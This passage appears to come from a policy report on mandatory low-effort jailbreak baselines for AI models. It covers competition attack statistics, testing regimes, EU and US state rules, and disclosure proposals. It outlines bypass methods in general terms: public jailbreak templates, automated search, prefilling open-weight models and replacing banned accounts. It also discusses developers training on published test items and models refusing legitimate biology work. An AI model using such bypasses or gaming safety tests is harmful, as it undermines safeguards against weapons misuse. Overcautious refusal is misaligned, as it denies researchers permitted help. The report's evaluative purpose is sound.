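These numbers look small partly because they are for a single attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about half the time at 1.4% and 95% of the time at 5.7%. The 50-attempt figures are upper limits, because requests differ in difficulty and account bans interrupt repeated attempts.

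Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions, where people adapted their attacks to a target to win prizes. An attack that takes little effort to rerun may have taken a lot of effort to invent.

The latest competition, in November, had 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages. Of these messages, 157,308 (2.8%) broke a model's safeguards. Success rates per message ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, broke any model's safeguards. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, but some of those who failed may have sent a few and left, so the competition is weak evidence of how a persistent beginner would do. It does show that a few skilled people can make models look much easier to break than most participants found them.

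The tracker also covers agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) appears to describe the same project and reports that open-weight models did worst when acting as autonomous agents. Agents can misbehave without being attacked, so that ranking doesn't necessarily apply to jailbreaks.

### How close each test comes

The table compares the four tests with what a specification of a minimal-effort adversary needs.

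| Test | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | 67 static techniques, a rule for combining them, staged testing, a 75% threshold, a judge with published error rates | Labour, account bans, adaptation after a refusal, refusals of harmless requests |
| MLCommons v1.0 | 11 known attacks, one answer per prompt, a matching plain request | The result of trying several attacks, closed models, cost |
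| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | A shared set of harmful and harmless requests, open-weight models without filters | Cost, and more sophisticated attacks |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Private attacks from competitions, a success rate per attempt | The result of repeated attempts, the effort of inventing the attacks |

FAR.AI's test comes closest. It is the only one of the four that converts its results into a price, and it reports results for ten plain attempts per request alongside those for the stronger attacks. Those ten attempts match what the Asker does in the example specification, except that the Asker may reword a request after a refusal.

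The random search is a less natural fit for a low-effort attacker. It uses the companies' APIs and needs software that most people would have to build. It also looks for a jailbreak that works on three quarters of the questions in a domain, while someone with one harmful question needs only one good answer. FAR.AI could represent low-effort attackers much more closely by adding one who pastes in unmodified public templates, pays for replacement accounts and stops at the first useful answer.

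## Whether the baseline should be mandatory

The main European and American rules for advanced AI don't require developers to report a low-effort baseline, and the four published tests have no legal force. Several leading models fall below the standard that Timm and colleagues call a "minimal bar", but the companies that make them risk only bad publicity. Anyone who wants to make such a test compulsory first has to decide what companies must do with it and who should enforce it.

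### What the rules require now

Companies can sign a European Union code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on the most advanced models, commits signatories to making their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Signatories must test the safeguards with techniques that are at least state of the art, and must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the people who might misuse it. The chapter's rules on testing do not set a minimum for the attacker, the number of attempts or the cost.

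A low-effort attack wouldn't satisfy these rules by itself, because the chapter defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. But signatories must also run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at set points in a model's life, and these don't have to meet the full standard. A low-effort baseline would fit among these lighter tests without any change to the text.

Three US states have passed very similar laws: California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1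 billion in damage. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model.

These duties don't specify an attacker, a number of attempts or a cost either. A developer could probably comply with a summary that gives a refusal rate and leaves out how hard anyone tried to get past the refusals.

| Rules | When they apply | Outside checks on safeguards | What the public sees |
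|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions | Summaries where necessary |
| California | Since January 2026 | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York | From January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois | Framework and audits from 2028 | Same as California, plus an annual independent audit | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report |

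The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, says the audits are the main difference from the other two states. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's framework and transparency requirements, not whether its safeguards resist attack. A company with weak safeguards could pass if it had followed its own framework.

Official guidance also lets developers choose which attackers to plan for. The UK AI Security Institute recommends a five-step process in which developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is enough. The institute encourages them to name the attackers they have in mind, but one company could plan for a bored teenager and another for a team of specialists, and both would be following the guidance.

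In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) consulted on draft guidance about misuse. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, asked it to strengthen the advice on red teaming so that red teams would learn the common ways of bypassing safeguards and test models in realistic conditions (CDT, 2024). That request covers only the attacker's knowledge and access, two of the nine conditions that a full specification has to set.

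### What developers disclose

Developers describe attacks in their reports on new models, but in units that are hard to compare. OpenAI gave the GPU-hours an automated search took for GPT-5.6, but counted attempts in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Meta claimed in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model had a 98% refusal rate for bioweapons.

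Readers can infer little about a patient attacker from the 98% figure alone. After 50 attempts at each request, the share of requests answered at least once could range from 2%, if the same few requests always get through, to 64%, if every request has the same 2% chance on each attempt.

Counting attempts would be familiar to these companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' disclosures with the European code and found reports of "pass@5" results in tests of dangerous knowledge. Pass@5 is the share of tasks a model completes at least once in five tries. Those tests measure a model's capabilities rather than its safeguards, but a developer could report safeguard tests in the same way.

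### GovAI's proposed standard

GovAI's report of June 2026 proposes a more consistent approach for biology. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each type of biological risk and for harmless prompts that the safeguards wrongly block.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs once they have.
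3. Report on each major version of a product separately, because the same model can have different protections on different platforms.
4. Specify how safeguards must get stronger as a model becomes more useful for causing biological harm.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
6. Give vetted researchers special access to models.
7. Add other forms of oversight if that access comes with looser restrictions.

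Attacker effort comes under the second recommendation. GovAI's summary doesn't define "easily" in terms of a particular attacker, number of attempts or price, so two companies could still report it differently. A shared low-effort baseline would be one way to fill this gap. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" for judging whether a product is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker, and a minimal-effort attacker could define the lowest level.

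The recommendation also covers the accuracy of jailbroken answers, which FAR.AI's test didn't check. If a jailbreak makes a model much worse at biology, its low price is less alarming. GovAI points out that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model and neglect access controls and monitoring, which matter most against attackers who rely on repetition.

### Having to run the test

A mandatory baseline could require a developer to run the test, publish the result, reach a certain score, or let outsiders do the testing. A rule could impose some of these duties without the others, so a company might be free to run the test and keep the result to itself, or to publish a poor score and release the model anyway.

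Running the test is the lightest requirement, and the strongest argument for it is that it can expose a weakness while the developer can still fix it. If DeepSeek had tried public jailbreaks before releasing the weights of V4-Pro, it would probably have found the one from social media that worked every time. Late discovery matters less for hosted models, because the company can still fix them after release.

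The test is also fairly cheap. The invented specification for the Asker, the Copier and the Automator covers 200 harmful requests, and the most it could cost a developer is:

| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asker and Copier | 12,000 one-minute attempts at $30 an hour | $6,000 |
| Automator | 100,000 attempts at two cents, plus setup | $2,150 |
| Marking | 600 answers, two experts, 10 minutes each at $120 an hour | $24,000 |

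The total of about $32,000 is less than 0.01% of the revenue at which the state laws start to apply, and the developer can give its own testers new accounts for free. The same total would be a serious expense for a university group, which could instead run only the Asker, for about $9,000, or use an automated judge and check a sample by hand.

Three quarters of the money goes on expert marking, and this is where the test could take effort away from more severe threats. Few people can tell whether instructions for a nerve agent would work, and 200 hours of their time might do more good in a search for new attacks. But marking would take that long only for a badly protected product, because when safeguards stop most requests, the attackers have few answers to submit.

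Running the baseline first could save specialists' time, because a developer could fix weaknesses to publicly known attacks before asking specialists to look for ones that are harder to find.

The objection is stronger if a company or regulator treats the baseline as a substitute for expert testing. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle biology tasks, argues that a single prompt to an agent is unlikely to lead to harm. People who want to build a weapon would probably need help with many tasks over weeks, and some of those tasks would look innocent. A test that sends 200 separate requests doesn't measure that kind of sustained help, so a duty to run it should supplement existing requirements, such as the European rule on state-of-the-art testing.

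### Having to publish the result

Publication would let people compare products. A company that reports a 98% refusal rate and one that reports a jailbreak after six hours of expert work may have equally good safeguards or very different ones. If both also reported how the same Copier did with 50 attempts, a customer or regulator could compare them on at least one measure.

Governments could use such a number too. When Claude Fable 5 came out, officials worried that people would get around its safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes how these officials improvised and raised their concerns informally. An agreed test would have given them and Anthropic a shared starting point, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute, which was partly about whether the answers obtained by bypassing the safeguards were dangerous at all.

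Standards for reporting test results already exist. For *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society on what developers should disclose about their tests of chemical and biological knowledge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then compared three companies' reports with the standard to find where they could be clearer. A similar checklist for safeguards could cover the nine conditions that fully specify the attacker.

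Once a score is public, developers have a reason to train for it. The usual defence is to keep the harmful requests secret, as MLCommons and Gray Swan do. To measure how much a developer has trained for the test, a tester can split a pool of requests at random, publish one half and hide the other. If attackers succeed on 4 of 200 published requests and 30 of 200 hidden ones, the difference is far too large to be luck, and the developer has probably trained on the published half.

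Test requests are hard to keep secret from a company that hosts its own model, because the tester has to send them to the company's servers. The company could then save them and train on the whole set after a single test. Signatories of the European code agree not to train on outside evaluators' tests without permission, and any mandatory baseline would need a similar rule.

Secrecy also stops other people from noticing bad questions, like the one about dating apps. Rotating the requests helps. If the tester replaced a quarter of them every three months, each would stay in use for a year, and qualified reviewers could then examine it without affecting future scores.

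The attacks can't be secret, since the Copier uses only public templates. But the tester could draw 20 at random from a public list of several hundred, and a developer who wanted to be sure of a good score would have to block nearly all of them. That would protect against people who copy templates, even if it did nothing against a specialist, so training for this part of the test has some value. But someone could mistake a good score for proof of security.

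Another worry is that publication would help attackers. The baseline uses known methods, so a report that gives only success rates reveals much less than a paper on a new jailbreak. Attackers can still learn from it which products are easiest to break, and if it named the templates that worked, they wouldn't have to search for them. Developers could publish the rates by subject and give the prompts only to people who need them. The three state laws allow companies to remove details for public safety as long as they describe what they removed and why.

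Testers also need somewhere to send a working attack before they publish. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, argue that the current reporting channels work badly. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction but require participants to sign broad confidentiality agreements. Anthropic has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

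One proposal would create an independent clearinghouse to grade each jailbreak, alert every affected company at once, and give them a limited time to fix it before the researcher can publish. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how often researchers find jailbreaks and how long companies take to fix them. Computer security has had a body like this since 1988. A delay for repairs makes sense for hosted models, but an open-weight model needs testing before its release.

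### Having to pass

Requiring models to pass would go further, because developers couldn't sell a model that failed until they improved it. The easiest way to pass would be to refuse more requests of every kind. *BioSecBench-Refusal* tested 16 combinations of models and agent software and found that many refused routine biology work, hindering legitimate research. They also failed to recognise many of the disguised threats, so frequent refusals don't guarantee good protection.

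Suppose low-effort attackers send 100 requests for every million from legitimate biologists (these figures are invented). A stricter filter cuts the attackers' success rate from 10% to 5% but raises wrongful refusals from 2% to 5%. It stops five more harmful requests and turns away 30,000 more legitimate ones. That might be worth it if the five requests concern a pandemic virus, but probably not if they concern a recreational drug.

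*BioSecBench-Refusal* found large differences between providers, which suggests that companies haven't agreed on how much research to give up for safety. It also argues that a public chatbot and a restricted platform for verified scientists shouldn't have to meet the same standard. A single pass mark would ignore the difference between them. Developers should at least have to report wrongful refusals beside the attack success rate, as GovAI recommends, so that readers can see how often a high-scoring model refuses legitimate requests.

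A pass/fail test can also give the wrong result by chance. Suppose a model passes if attackers succeed on no more than 10 of 200 requests, or 5%. A model with a true attack success rate of 4% would fail 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 7% would pass 17% of the time. With 1,000 requests and a limit of 50, each error would happen about 5% of the time or less, but the test would cost up to five times as much. A company could also keep retesting a model until it passed by chance, so the rules would have to limit retests or count all of them.

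A pass mark might also amount to a ban on open-weight models with any dangerous knowledge. A realistic baseline for these models would have to include prefilling, which worked on every large recent model that FAR.AI tested. Filtering the training data might let some models pass, though it did little to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. People disagree about whether such models should be available at all, and legislators should probably settle that directly rather than leave it to whoever writes the test.

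### Letting outsiders run it

A developer that tests its own product has a reason to choose gentle requests and a strict judge. Outside testers have less reason to do so, but those that depend on a developer for access or income may not be fully independent either.

A low-effort baseline is easier for outsiders to run than other safety tests. Evaluators who measure a model's underlying abilities often need a version without filters, which only the developer can supply. SecureBio, for example, follows a standard called AEF-1 and asks for such versions, along with ones as close as possible to the finished product. A low-effort attacker uses the finished product, so a tester can sign up as a customer.

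The main obstacle is getting permission to test. Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that asking for harmful answers breaks companies' usage policies, and that the legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Signatories to the European code, however, promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. American law could include a similar protection, which might do more good than making companies test themselves.

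Account bans need separate treatment. They are a real safeguard, so a tester shouldn't just switch them off, but a company could also use them to stop an embarrassing test. The two sides could agree that the company records when it would have banned each account and lets the test continue. The tester could then calculate the success rate and the attacker's costs with and without bans.

### Who could impose it

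Journals and conferences could act first by refusing to publish a new defence unless its inventors report how it performs against plain requests, repeated requests and a few public templates, alongside an adaptive attack. AutoAttack has played a similar role for image classifiers. A publication requirement wouldn't apply to commercial products, whose developers don't need a journal's approval, but it would catch some weak defences before companies adopt them.

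A large developer could also make the baseline legally binding on itself by writing it into its published framework. All three state laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. In Illinois, an auditor would check each year whether the developer had done so. But companies with poor safeguards are the least likely to volunteer.

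The state laws could put some pressure on companies. They require each company's framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a standards body adopted a low-effort baseline, companies would at least have to explain how they handled it, without new legislation.

A law that listed particular jailbreak templates would be out of date within months. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years, with faster updates only in exceptional cases. That pace is reasonable for general principles but far too slow for a list of jailbreaks. The law could instead require the test and leave the attacker's methods, tools and prices to a technical document that specialists update several times a year.

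New York may be able to require the baseline without new legislation, because the office that will enforce the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The office could name a version of the attacker and set an expiry date, after which developers would have to test against a newer version even if their models hadn't changed.
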